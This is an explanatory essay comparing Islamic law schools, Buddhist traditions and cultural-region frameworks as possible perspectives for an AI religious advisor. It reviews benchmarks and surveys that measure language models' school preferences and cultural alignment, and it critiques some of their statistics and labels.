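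Malikis allow eating crab. In a hadith from Malik's *Muwatta*, reproduced by Hadith Unlocked, Muhammad says that the sea's water is pure and that "that which is dead in it is halal" (lawful). The hadith doesn't mention crabs, but the fourteenth-century manual of Khalil, a standard Maliki text, permits sea animals in general, including those that can live on land for a long time. Hanafis also accept the hadith, but according to SeekersGuidance's *I Have Found a Hadith Permitting Eating Seafood*, they read it together with the verse about foul things and conclude that it refers to fish.

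Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*, a thirteenth-century Hanbali work, mentions crab specifically. It reports that Ahmad ibn Hanbal saw no harm in crab and, when asked whether it needed slaughtering, said no.

Shafi'is disagree among themselves. Like the Malikis, they generally allow sea animals, but many of them forbid animals that live both on land and in water. In the *Minhaj al-Talibin*, a thirteenth-century manual that Shafi'is still study, al-Nawawi counts crabs, frogs and snakes among these animals and forbids them. In his much longer *al-Majmu'*, he concludes that everything in the sea is lawful except frogs. In *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 118*, the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, a Malaysian government body, permits mud crabs because they live in water and survive outside it only briefly. The ruling depends partly on how the crab lives, so it could differ between species.

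Ja'fari law also forbids crab. Ali al-Sistani, a very widely followed jurist in Najaf, Iraq, allows no seafood except shrimp and fish with scales, according to the Office of Al-Sayyid Ali Al-Sistani's *Question & Answer* page. *Is lobster halal?*, from I.M.A.M., a Shia organization in the United States, gives the hadiths behind the rule. In one from *al-Kafi*, the seventh imam, Musa al-Kazim, forbids catfish, turtles and an animal that I.M.A.M. translates as "lobster", though the Arabic word usually means crab. In another, an imam permits shrimp because it is "a type of fish".

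Someone reasoning by analogy might expect the same rule for shrimp and crab, since both are crustaceans without scales. Ijtihadnet, another Shia site, acknowledges that perhaps nobody can explain the essential difference, but says the rule stands because the imams' reports draw the distinction. Sunnis respect Musa al-Kazim as a pious scholar, but his word alone would not bind them.

The Ja'fari and Hanafi schools both forbid eating crab, for quite different reasons, while the Maliki school permits it. An advisor who knows only that someone is Sunni therefore knows almost nothing about which ruling they follow. The label "Shia" is more informative, at least for Twelvers, but they share the prohibition with the Hanafis, the largest Sunni school.

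### Where the branch does matter

Muslims divide differently over the beef. The Quran allows them to eat the food of "those who were given the Scripture", meaning Jews and Christians. All four Sunni schools take this to include meat if the animal is slaughtered properly, though they disagree about the conditions. Most Ja'fari jurists, including Sistani, require a Muslim butcher. They follow reports in which the imams explain that "food" in this verse means grain and the like. If the friend bought the beef from a Christian butcher who slaughters by hand, a Sunni guest can probably eat it, but a Ja'fari guest probably can't.

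Temporary marriage is an even clearer case. The couple agree on a fixed period and a payment to the woman, and the marriage ends without a divorce when the period does. Sunnis and Twelvers agree that Muhammad permitted it at some point. Sunnis hold that he later banned it for good, citing hadiths in their most trusted collections, including one from Ali himself. Twelvers reject those reports. They hold that the second caliph, Umar, imposed the ban, that he had no authority to repeal what the Prophet had allowed, and that the imams confirmed the permission.

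Sunnis and Shia disagree about temporary marriage because the answer depends on whose reports to believe and whose authority counts, and those questions are what divide the two branches. But "Ja'fari" is a better label for the permission than "Shia", since Zaydis, who are also Shia, forbid it.

| School | Crab | Beef from a Christian butcher | Temporary marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
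| Maliki | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Shafi'i | Disputed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Hanbali | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ja'fari | Forbidden | Forbidden for most jurists | Allowed |

### Which Sunni school do models favor?

If a user asks a legal question without naming a school, a language model has to answer from one school or blend several. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, March 2026) tested which school a model chooses. The benchmark has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Quran, hadith and law. In 800 of the legal questions, all four options are correct, one for each Sunni school. The model sees no school names and has to reply with a single letter. A model with no preference should pick each school about 25% of the time.

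The team took the rulings from Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's twentieth-century encyclopedia of the four schools. Language models extracted the rulings and wrote the questions. A professor at al-Azhar University in Cairo checked a sample of 213 from the whole legal part and approved 207.

Preferences varied among the 26 models tested. Gemini 3 Flash split its answers almost evenly, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32–33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Hanafi preference may come from training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. That explanation is doubtful, because Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, and the Maliki school has long been important in Kuwait, Bahrain and the Emirates.

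The statistics also contain an apparent inconsistency. To check whether a preference could be chance, the team used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the four shares are from 25%:

χ² = N × Σ (share − 0.25)² / 0.25

N is the number of answers. Testing 26 models at the usual 5% level would produce a false alarm or two by luck, so the team divided 5% by 26, which raises the cutoff for χ² from 7.8 to about 14.9. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5 passed, with a χ² of 16.06. But GPT-5.1 should have passed easily. Its χ² is smallest if the other three schools shared the remaining answers equally, at about 21.5% each, and even then:

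χ² = 800 × (0.106² + 3 × 0.0353²) / 0.25 ≈ 48

A Hanafi share of 32% gives at least 21, so the Arabic models should have passed as well.

The paper's results would be consistent if the team had counted far fewer than 800 preference answers. With 200, GPT-5.1's χ² would be at least 12, which could be enough to pass the ordinary test but fail the corrected one, as the paper reports. With 250 or more, it would have passed both. The team also appears to have scored only about 35 of the benchmark's supposed 780 questions comparing the schools, since 25 of the 26 models' scores on them are whole multiples of 1/35. Either all 800 preference answers counted and the paper dismisses real preferences in several models, or only about 200 did and the test was much smaller than described.

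A second problem is that four correct options may not give four different answers. One sample question asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid under the Hanafi option and invalid under the other three, which differ only in wording. A model that chose evenly among the options on questions like this would tell women three times out of four that they need a guardian. Ja'fari law also treats the marriage as valid, but the test includes no Shia law. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge this omission and plan to add Shia law.

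It's also unclear that users need an even split. Abdelaal and colleagues worry that a Maliki who gets Hanbali answers may adopt rulings that Malikis reject. But a model that split its answers evenly among the four Sunni schools would give that user a Maliki answer only about a quarter of the time, without identifying which answers were Maliki. A model that always gave the Hanbali ruling would look extremely biased on this test, but if its answers were labeled as Hanbali, it would at least be useful to Hanbalis.

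### How well models know each school

An advisor could avoid the problem by asking for the user's school, as long as the model knows what that school teaches. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tests this with FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions, mainly about worship. Each question is answered for all four Sunni schools in both English and Arabic, which gives 960 question-answer pairs. One question concerns funeral prayers for someone whose body is elsewhere. Hanafis and Malikis disagree about eating crab, but neither school prescribes these prayers, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis do.

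The researchers named the school in each question and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with the reference answers, after checking its judgments against human ones. These are the shares of fully correct answers in English for the three best of the six models:

| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
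| Fanar | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |

Atif and colleagues write that only GPT-4o shows a marked gap between schools, but in their own results Gemini's gap is nearly as wide, at 16 points compared with GPT-4o's 19. They suspect that the web has more Hanafi material, particularly on the question-and-answer site IslamQA.org. Errors in the reference answers might also explain part of the gap. The researchers corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes, but they knew Hanafi law best, so they may have missed more errors in the answers for the other schools. The gaps were smaller in Arabic, but the scores were also lower. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 46% to 28%, even though the questions were originally in Arabic.

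Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would admit ignorance, which Muslim jurists have long regarded as a virtue. On a tenth of the questions, they told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, adding that a mistake would send them to jail. In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the questions and got about 1% wrong. In English, it declined 20% and got about 40% wrong, while GPT-4o declined none and got about 45% wrong. A model's caution in one language is evidently a poor guide to its caution in another.

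These are old models, and newer ones are more accurate. On IslamicMMLU's legal questions with a single right answer, GPT-4o scored 78.5% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1%, though choosing from four options is easier than writing out a ruling.

Neither test covers Shia law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, February 2026) does, with 718 items from 38 legal texts that span 1,200 years. It covers seven schools: the four large Sunni ones, the Zahiri, the Ja'fari and the Zaydi. (The paper's comparison with other benchmarks lists three of the seven as Shia, but the Zahiri school is Sunni.) Seven of the 38 texts are Shia. GPT-5 did best of the nine models, with 67.65% of answers correct and 21.25% containing invented or false material.

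Much of the benchmark tests knowledge of books more than knowledge of rulings. The largest task, with 267 items, asks whether a given book discusses a given concept. Only five items ask for a comparison between schools, and the example Elmahjub and colleagues print contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, a founder of the same school. The overall score weights all 13 tasks equally, so one answer about comparing schools moves a model's total by 1.5 points. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 2 points.

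The most useful result for an advisor comes from 51 questions that each contain a deliberate mistake. One asks how a "major Maliki work" organizes its material, but the book is a famous Hanafi one. When given worked examples first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4 of the 51 false premises and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. A weaker model could easily confirm a user's mistake about which school a rule belongs to.

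### What the name of a school leaves open

Crab is allowed for a Moroccan Maliki but forbidden for a Pakistani Hanafi or an Iranian Twelver, so an AI advisor that presents either rule as "the Islamic view" will mislead some Muslims. Elmahjub and colleagues cite Malaysian scholars who recommend that AI systems either state which legal tradition they are using or give answers from several.

Naming the school doesn't remove all the disagreement. A Shafi'i can find both rulings on crab in books by the same author. Hanafis disagree about whether shrimp are fish, the only seafood their school permits. Many eat shrimp because classical Arabic dictionaries list it as a fish, while others go by modern zoology and refuse. Among Shia jurists, Shobayri writes in *questions about Crab* that most do not permit eating crab, which implies that some do. In practice a Twelver follows one jurist, so "Ja'fari,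 according to Sistani" is a more accurate heading than "Ja'fari".

Many Muslims don't follow a school strictly, or at all. When the Pew Research Center asked Muslims in 2012 whether they were Sunni, Shia or something else, 74% in Kazakhstan and 56% in Indonesia said they were "just a Muslim". Many Salafis object on principle to binding oneself to a school and want rulings to come directly from the Quran and hadith. Ifta's *Seafood* reasons similarly, listing each school's rulings on sea animals in a footnote but arguing from the Quran's general permission that all sea animals are lawful, including crab. Some jurists have also held that ordinary believers have no school of their own and follow whichever scholar they ask.

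A list of five school names may not help a guest like this much. An advisor could instead ask whether the guest trusts the guidance of a particular scholar or mosque. If not, it can explain what the jurists disagree about, such as whether crabs are among the "foul things" and whether they count as land animals, and let the guest judge which argument is stronger.

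## Theravada, Mahayana and Vajrayana Buddhism as perspectives

Theravāda, Mahāyāna and Vajrayāna don't divide Buddhism the way law schools such as the Hanafi and Maliki divide Islam, though the labels are easy to list and may appeal to a builder who has already divided Islam by law school. Mahāyāna took shape in India around two thousand years ago and spread through China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam, while Theravāda became the main form in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. Vajrayāna, or tantric Buddhism, grew out of Mahāyāna some centuries later and is the main form in Tibet, Mongolia and Bhutan. It adds mantras, visualizations and secret vows, which practitioners consider a faster route to the same goal.

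### How Buddhist schools differ from law schools

Buddhist schools start from different scriptures, unlike Hanafis and Malikis, who start from the same Quran and disagree about whether it permits eating crab. Theravādins rely on the Pāli canon. Chinese and Tibetan Buddhists have translations of many early discourses, but they also accept many Mahāyāna sutras, which Theravādins regard as later compositions. The Pluralism Project's *Introduction to Buddhism* lists this flexibility about the canon as a feature of Mahāyāna.

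The schools also have different ideals. The Theravāda ideal is the arhat, who has ended greed, hatred and delusion and will not be reborn. The Mahāyāna ideal is the bodhisattva. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, early Buddhists used that word for the Buddha in his former lives, while in Mahāyāna it means any practitioner who has vowed to seek awakening for everyone's sake.

| | Theravāda | Chinese Buddhism | Tibetan Buddhism |
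|---|---|---|---|
| Scriptures | Pāli canon | Chinese canon | Tibetan canon, including tantras |
| Monks' code | Theravāda, 227 rules | Dharmaguptaka, 250 rules | Mūlasarvāstivāda, about 253 rules |
| Ideal | Arhat | Bodhisattva | Bodhisattva, partly by tantric methods |

The three monastic codes all come from early India and share most of their serious rules. The Chinese pilgrim Yijing, who lived in Indian monasteries in the late seventh century, wrote that Mahāyāna and non-Mahāyāna monks kept the same discipline, and that the Mahāyāna monks were simply those who venerated bodhisattvas and read Mahāyāna sutras. A Tibetan monk today may keep a monastic code, bodhisattva vows and tantric vows at once, so an advisor that lists Mahāyāna and Vajrayāna separately will count much of his ethics twice.

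A Muslim jurist can rule on what any believer may eat, but Buddhist monastic codes bind only monks and nuns, and no authority rules for all Buddhists, or even all Theravādins. Thailand's Supreme Sangha Council, for example, governs monks in Thailand. The closest Buddhist equivalent of the Amman Message is a list of nine points common to Theravāda and Mahāyāna, which the Sri Lankan monk Walpola Rahula drafted and the World Buddhist Sangha Council approved in 1967. The points include the Four Noble Truths and compassion for all living beings, but none concerns meat.

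### Eating the beef and the crab

In the *Jīvaka Sutta*, a Pāli discourse, the physician Jīvaka asks about a rumor that people slaughter animals for the Buddha and that he knowingly eats the meat. The Buddha denies it. He says a monk must refuse meat if he has seen, heard or suspects that someone killed the animal for him, and may otherwise eat it. The Pāli monastic code has the same rule and also bans ten kinds of meat, which include elephant, dog and snake but not beef or crab.

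Under this rule, a Theravāda monk at a meal served before noon might be able to accept the beef but have to refuse the crab. The friend probably bought the beef from a shop, so the cow died before anyone planned the meal. But people often buy crabs alive, in which case the friend would have boiled them for the guests. The rule doesn't bind a lay guest, but one who has undertaken not to kill should hesitate to ask for crab in advance, because that comes close to ordering a killing.

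In the *Laṅkāvatāra Sūtra*, an Indian Mahāyāna text that reached China by the fifth century, the Buddha forbids all meat. He says that over countless past lives, every animal has been our mother or father. He also rejects the reasoning behind the Pāli rule, arguing that butchers kill for money, so the buyer shares the guilt, and that if nobody ate meat, nobody would kill animals for it. He describes the more permissive rules in other texts as steps toward this ban. Theravādins can answer that the historical Buddha never said any of this, but the argument about buyers doesn't depend on who made it. Like Kagan's calculation, it has less force once the friend has already bought the food.

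In China the ban gained force through the *Brahma Net Sutra*, which was probably composed there in the fifth century. It has ten major and forty-eight minor precepts for bodhisattvas, and the third minor precept forbids eating meat on the grounds that it destroys the seed of compassion. Laypeople can take these precepts too. In the early sixth century Emperor Wu of Liang, a devout Buddhist, pressed the monasteries to give up meat, and Chinese monks and nuns are generally vegetarian today.

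In other Mahāyāna countries, many clergy eat meat. Japan's government lifted its ban on clergy eating meat in 1872, and many Japanese priests now eat it. Tibetans accept the *Laṅkāvatāra* as scripture, but their monastic code has the same test as the Pāli one, crops grow poorly at high altitude, and some tantric feasts call for a taste of meat. In *Food of Sinful Demons* (2018), the historian Geoffrey Barstow describes many Tibetan lamas who argued for vegetarianism and a majority who kept eating meat. Tibetans who eat meat often prefer large animals, since one yak feeds many people while a plate of shrimp takes dozens of lives. This reasoning also favors the beef over the crab, but it doesn't depend on whom the animal was killed for.

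The schools agree more about non-violence to animals than about eating meat. Finnigan's *Buddhism and Animal Ethics* reconstructs five early Indian Buddhist arguments for extending non-violence to animals, which appeal to suffering, compassion, the nature of the self, karma and rebirth. A Thai monk could accept all five and still eat meat that people put in his bowl, because he considers killing an animal and eating one to be different acts.

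### Killing from compassion

In the *Skill in Means Sutra*, a Mahāyāna text, the Buddha recalls a former life as a ship's captain named Great Compassion. His ship carries five hundred merchants and a robber who plans to murder them all. The captain learns of the plan in a dream. If he does nothing, the merchants will die and the robber will spend ages in hell. If he warns the merchants, they will kill the robber in anger and go to hell themselves. So the captain kills the robber, expecting to go to hell in their place. Instead the robber goes to a heaven, and the act shortens the captain's own time in the cycle of rebirth by a hundred thousand eons. Asaṅga, an Indian Mahāyāna philosopher of about the fourth century, drew from cases like this the general rule that a bodhisattva who kills with horror at the act and compassion for the person killed commits no fault.

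Theravāda commentators deny that anyone could kill out of compassion, as the captain did. They base this view on the Abhidhamma, a systematic analysis that divides experience into very brief mental events, each with its own moral quality. Killing has five components: a living being, awareness that it is alive, the intention to kill it, the action, and the death. Gethin (2004), in *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion?*, explains that on this view compassion and the intention to kill cannot be present in the mind together. Compassion may come first, but the decision to kill involves aversion. The commentators hold that even when a king laughs as he orders a thief's execution, the intention behind the order is unpleasant.

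Damien Keown pointed to a case in the Pāli monastic code in which some monks, out of compassion, spoke to a sick monk in favor of death, and he died. The Buddha ruled that they had committed an offense that ends a monk's career. Keown concluded that an act can be wrong even when the motive is good. Gethin replied, using the commentaries, that the monks came to aim at the sick man's death, whatever they had felt at first. In *On Compassionate Killing and the Abhidhamma's "Psychological Ethics"* (2016), Keown defends his reading and argues that the case reveals deeper problems in the Abhidhamma's approach.

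Keown's reading is closer to the wording of the case, but Gethin better explains how the commentators understood it. An advisor's Theravāda entry should probably follow the commentators and identify them as its source, since other Theravādins may disagree. *Theravāda Moral Dilemmas and the Micro-Dynamics of Mental Factors* (2026) notes that many Buddhists accept breaking a precept out of care.

Teng (2023), in *Is Killing with Good-will a Necessary Evil?*, suggests that people find Buddhist views of well-meant killing puzzling because they expect Buddhist ethics to be more consistent and practical than it is. Buddhists can regard such killing as bad karma without opposing it absolutely. This fits the captain, who kills the robber even though he expects to go to hell for it.

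Suppose a Buddhist user, like the Catholic in the FaithfulBench scenario, must decide by Friday whether to approve assisted death for a dying father. An advisor answering from the Theravāda Abhidhamma would say no, and would add that part of what feels like compassion may be distress at watching him suffer. Stopping treatment is a separate question. The Pāli commentary on the monastic code allows a monk with a long and incurable illness to refuse food and medicine when nursing him is exhausting his companions.

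A Mahāyāna answer can't rule out compassionate killing in principle, but the captain is a poor precedent for euthanasia. The father isn't about to harm anyone, and no dream has shown his child what will happen next. Buddhists also believe that karma follows a person into the next life, so death may not end the suffering. The advice under both entries would probably be against euthanasia, for different reasons. The offense of speaking in favor of death also appears in the Chinese and Tibetan monastic codes, so a monk of any of the three branches who recommended assisted death would risk his ordination. An advisor that reports only that "Mahāyāna permits compassionate killing" would give a false idea of what a Mahāyāna monk is likely to tell this family.

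### The Dhammapada as common ground

Kadous and colleagues chose the Dhammapada as FaithfulBench's Buddhist anchor because no other book is as widely shared. The Pāli version has 423 verses in 26 chapters, and related collections survive in Sanskrit and Gāndhārī, a language of ancient northwestern India. Thich Nhat Hanh, in a 2009 text in Plum Village's *Recommended References*, traces the first Chinese version to a third-century lay translator who used two sources, one from the Sarvāstivāda school and one from the school that became Theravāda.

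The Dhammapada gives much advice about anger, carelessness, friendship and self-control, but it contains no bodhisattva vow, tantric practice or rule about meat. One verse teaches that because everyone fears death, we should put ourselves in others' place and neither kill nor cause anyone to kill. All the schools accept this, but they disagree about whether a guest who eats beef causes killing. Under the Pāli rule, the guest is responsible only if the animal was killed for them. According to the *Laṅkāvatāra*, anyone who pays for meat is responsible.

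Because Buddhism has no canon that all schools share, Kadous and colleagues supplemented the Dhammapada with other early discourses, tales of the Buddha's past lives, and Mahāyāna, Zen, Pure Land and Vajrayāna material. They also put points specific to one school into the judges' guidance for individual scenarios. But they told the models only that the user was "Buddhist". With the one-page guide, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged +0.99 on these scenarios and Inkling +1.00. These high scores show that the models can give advice in line with shared Buddhist teaching, but not whether they would answer a Thai and a Chinese Buddhist differently when they should.

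A single guide can hide differences within a tradition, as the Protestant scenarios show. The first version covered six denominational families, and average scores under the guide ranged from +0.79 for Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 for Methodist ones. Kadous and colleagues replaced that version with the questions on which seven Protestant traditions agreed. They did no comparable study of Buddhist schools.

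The Buddhist module is also still a draft. Its reviewer, Benjamin Olsen, is a co-author and Byzantine-rite Catholic who has studied Buddhist and Taoist sources. He was also assigned three other modules, and he had not finished reviewing this one when the team submitted the paper. A review by a Theravāda monk and a Pure Land priest would be more informative, because each would notice omissions the other might miss.

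### BuddhaBot's early texts

In 2021, Kyoto University professor Seiji Kumagai and Toshikazu Furuya, who later founded the startup Teraverse together, announced BuddhaBot. They began with a Japanese translation of the *Suttanipāta*, considered the oldest collection of the Buddha's discourses (The Japan Times, 2025), and later added the Dhammapada and the Udānavarga. They arranged the texts as questions and answers, and the software replied with the Buddha's words unchanged. BuddhaBot-Plus, from 2023, supplies a passage and has ChatGPT explain it.

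Kyoto University's *Launch of BuddhaBot (Buddhist Dialogue AI) for Buddhist Communities Overseas Use* (2025) says that learning from original texts solves the problem of uncertain sources. That is true of the quoted passage, but a general-purpose model writes the explanation and may bring in the secular habits that Kadous and colleagues found.

The same team has built bots for later forms of Buddhism. ShinranBot uses a hymn by Shinran, who founded Japan's largest Pure Land school in the thirteenth century, and VasubandhuBot uses the *Abhidharmakośa*, a philosophical work by a fourth-century Indian monk. Kyoto University's *仏教対話 AI の多様化に成功* (2023) compares the three bots' answers to four questions. Asked how to make more friends, BuddhaBot recommends sharing with people, understanding them and supporting them. ShinranBot recommends chanting the name of the Buddha Amida and embodying his compassion.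 VasubandhuBot recommends analyzing the elements of existence to remove the mental defilements that cause quarrels.

Some of the apparent difference between these three perspectives may come from giving each bot so little to read. ShinranBot recommends chanting in all four answers, and VasubandhuBot recommends analyzing the elements of existence in all four. The labels are also questionable. The university presents Vasubandhu as a great Mahāyāna philosopher, but by tradition he wrote the *Abhidharmakośa* before he adopted Mahāyāna. The 2025 announcement describes the book as Theravāda philosophy, although it mainly sets out and criticizes the doctrines of the Sarvāstivāda, a different early school.

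In 2023 the team said it might build a bot for each country from the literature of that country's schools, and it was in talks with Bhutan. Bhutan's Central Monastic Body, which belongs to a Vajrayāna school, later requested BuddhaBot for its monks. In February 2025 the bot's sources were still the three early collections. The planned additions included monastic rules, Mahāyāna philosophy and Pure Land texts, but the announcement named no tantric or Tibetan works. Under the schedule, 100 to 200 monks would test the bot first, and Buddhist communities would have general use of it by early 2028. Kyoto University's *Article on “BuddhaBot” Developed by Prof. Kumagai Published in Business Bhutan* (2025) reported in October that the first trial was under way.

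For the latest version, in February 2026, the group put BuddhaBot-Plus into a walking humanoid robot called Buddharoid. Kyoto University's *仏教 AI ヒューマノイドロボット「ブッダロイド」の開発* (2026) still describes the software as drawing on early scriptures. Jiji Press's *Japanese Group Develops Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that Buddharoid answers people's concerns "from a Buddhist perspective", without naming a school.

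Early texts are a reasonable starting point, since every school honors the historical Buddha and the monks in Bhutan asked for this bot. But these texts are not neutral on meat. The *Suttanipāta* includes a poem in which an earlier Buddha, criticized for eating meat, replies that killing, stealing and lying make a person unclean, but eating meat does not. If BuddhaBot answered the dinner question from that passage, it would contradict the *Laṅkāvatāra* without telling the user that the texts disagree.

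No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare models' answers across Buddhist schools as *IslamicMMLU* does across Sunni schools. The closest tests measure translation. *PaliBench* (2026) tested ten models on 1,700 Pāli passages and found that the best systems stayed within the normal range of variation among human translators on more than 93% of passages. *MITRA* (2026) found that the models it compared translated Buddhist Chinese best, and that Pāli translation remained worse than translation from Chinese, Sanskrit and Tibetan even after further training. An advisor that works from the original languages might therefore read Mahāyāna scriptures more accurately than Theravāda ones. Neither test measures which school a model follows when it answers a user's question about, for example, diet.

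### Is Mahāyāna one perspective?

Mahāyāna Buddhists can disagree about both meat and compassionate killing. The *Brahma Net* precepts forbid meat, while the standard Tibetan bodhisattva vows, which draw on Asaṅga, do not. The first major *Brahma Net* precept forbids killing and states no exception, although some East Asian commentators added one from Asaṅga. Under the Tibetan vows, refusing to break a precept can be a fault when compassion requires breaking it. A Chinese nun and a Tibetan nun could both call themselves Mahāyāna Buddhists and keep bodhisattva vows, yet give opposite answers on both questions.

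Zen and Pure Land Buddhists differ over what good conduct can achieve. Zen teachers emphasize awakening through one's own practice, especially meditation. The Pure Land teacher Shinran taught that people cannot free themselves and must rely on Amida. A follower recorded him as saying that if even a good person can be born in Amida's Pure Land, an evil person certainly can. His reason was that people who know they are evil don't rely on their own virtue. A follower of Shinran might still refuse the beef out of pity for the cow, but wouldn't expect the refusal to bring them closer to awakening. But in China, many Buddhists combine Chan (the Chinese form of Zen) with Pure Land practice, so separate entries would divide what they treat as one way of life.

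For the dinner question, asking which precepts a Buddhist user has taken may be more useful than asking which branch they belong to. A Chinese laywoman who has taken the *Brahma Net* precepts has promised not to eat meat, while a sister who attends the same temple but has taken only the five basic precepts has not.

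## Civilizations and cultural regions as perspectives

Many people have never taken a precept or asked a jurist for a ruling, but have learned from relatives and neighbors how a decent guest behaves where they live. To represent them, the builder of an AI advisor could list civilizations or cultural regions instead of religions and schools.

### Huntington's civilizations and the Inglehart–Welzel map

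The political scientist Samuel Huntington drew up the best-known list of civilizations in a 1993 article and in *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996). He defined a civilization as the broadest cultural group people identify with, short of humanity. Its members share a history, customs and institutions, but he gave religion the most weight. He listed Western, Latin American, Orthodox, Islamic, Sinic (Chinese), Hindu, Japanese and "possibly" African civilizations. He wanted to predict conflicts after the Cold War, so he needed groups whose members would side with one another, which people can do without agreeing about ethics.

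Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped countries using answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in which national samples from about a hundred countries answer the same questions. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses ten items, including happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. Principal component analysis, a statistical procedure, is used to find the two combinations of answers that best separate the countries. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The 2023 version of the map has eight groups of countries, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*.

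| Country | Huntington | Inglehart–Welzel map |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Western | English-speaking |
| Germany | Western | Protestant Europe |
| Japan | Japanese | Confucian |
| India | Hindu | West and South Asia |
| Egypt | Islamic | African-Islamic |
| Ghana | African | African-Islamic |

The map isn't an independent check on Huntington. Inglehart and Wayne Baker, who published an early version in 2000, explained that they had used his civilizations as a guide when drawing the boundaries. The survey data determine each country's position, but the boundaries around the groups also reflect a judgment about history.

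The labels can also mislead. None of the ten items is about Confucius. A "Confucian" entry based on the map would describe average opinion in countries such as China, Japan and South Korea, where many people have never read Mengzi. An entry based on Mengzi's writings could easily conflict with it.

Neither method produces a good answer about the beef and crab. A builder using Huntington's list would probably have the Hindu entry refuse the beef because of the religion. A builder using the map would have to guess, since none of its ten items concerns food, animals or hosts.

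### Asking a model to answer as a country

AI researchers mostly use the map to find out whose values a language model's answers resemble. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions and plotted each model as if it were a country. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from African-Islamic ones.

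They then tried country prompting, in which the model has to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. They measured how far the answers were from that country's real position:

distance = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

With the three newest models, the prompt reduced this distance for 71–81% of countries.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, models told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers in the Catholic European zone. Naming a country moved their answers toward that country's position, but consistently not far enough. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* reports that naming a country in the prompt also helps open-weight models, which anyone can download, though it fails for some countries.

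The models' exact positions on the map are less reliable than the general pattern. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small or old. Two refused too many questions to be plotted, and the other ten landed in the self-expression half of the map. But changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units, the same distance that separates GPT-4o from Claude Sonnet 4.6 under a neutral prompt. Two sizes of the same Chinese model, Qwen2.5, were 4.8 units apart.

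For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise with the differences they were trying to measure:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation from resampling + variation from rewording) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases, the ratio was above 1, so the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. An advisor's "Latin American" answer could depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on views held in Latin America.

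Country prompting also hides disagreement. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation* found that the models' answers for a country were much more concentrated than those of the people who live there. Suppose 60% of a country's people would eat the crab. A model that answers yes nearly every time matches the majority, but a user wouldn't learn that the other 40% disagree.

### How much variation lies between groups?

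A region is a more useful unit if people within it resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured this with cultural F_ST, which they adapted from population genetics:

F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both groups combined give different answers to a question, and H_g is that chance for two people from the same group. The result is the share of total variation that lies between the groups.

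Suppose people in two regions of equal size answer yes or no when asked whether a guest should eat crab. Two thirds say yes in the north and one third in the south.

H_T = 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

H_g = 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

F_ST = (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2) = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

Only 11% of the variation lies between the regions, yet most northerners would eat the crab and most southerners would not. If 95% of northerners and 70% of southerners would eat it, F_ST is still about 0.11, even though the two majorities now agree. F_ST therefore measures how different two groups are, but an advisor can't tell from it whether they should get different answers.

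Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged F_ST, the share of variation that lies between two populations, over a large set of World Values Survey questions, using 170,247 people in 80 countries. The distance from the United States is 0.026 for Canada, 0.093 for India, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt, the farthest country. So even when Americans are compared with Egyptians, more than three quarters of the variation is within the two countries.

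Some of the distances fit Huntington's civilizations. Vietnam, South Korea and Hong Kong are the three places closest to China, at 0.057, 0.073 and 0.085. But Russia, which he classed as Orthodox, is slightly closer to China (0.089) than Taiwan is (0.092). Singapore, where most people are ethnically Chinese, is 0.124 from China and 0.038 from the United States. Japan is about equally far from both, which fits Huntington's view of Japan as a separate civilization better than it fits the map's Confucian zone. In an interview with Nautilus, Muthukrishna said that Hong Kong is about as close to Britain as it is to China.

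The researchers also compared regions within large populations. The average distance was 0.11 between regions of India, 0.09 within the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States. On average, Indian regions differ from one another slightly more than India as a whole differs from the United States. This is partly because India's internal variety raises H_g, which lowers its distance from everywhere else. Some regional samples may also have been as small as 100 people, and small samples exaggerate differences. Still, a single entry for India would cover a population about as varied as the European Union's.

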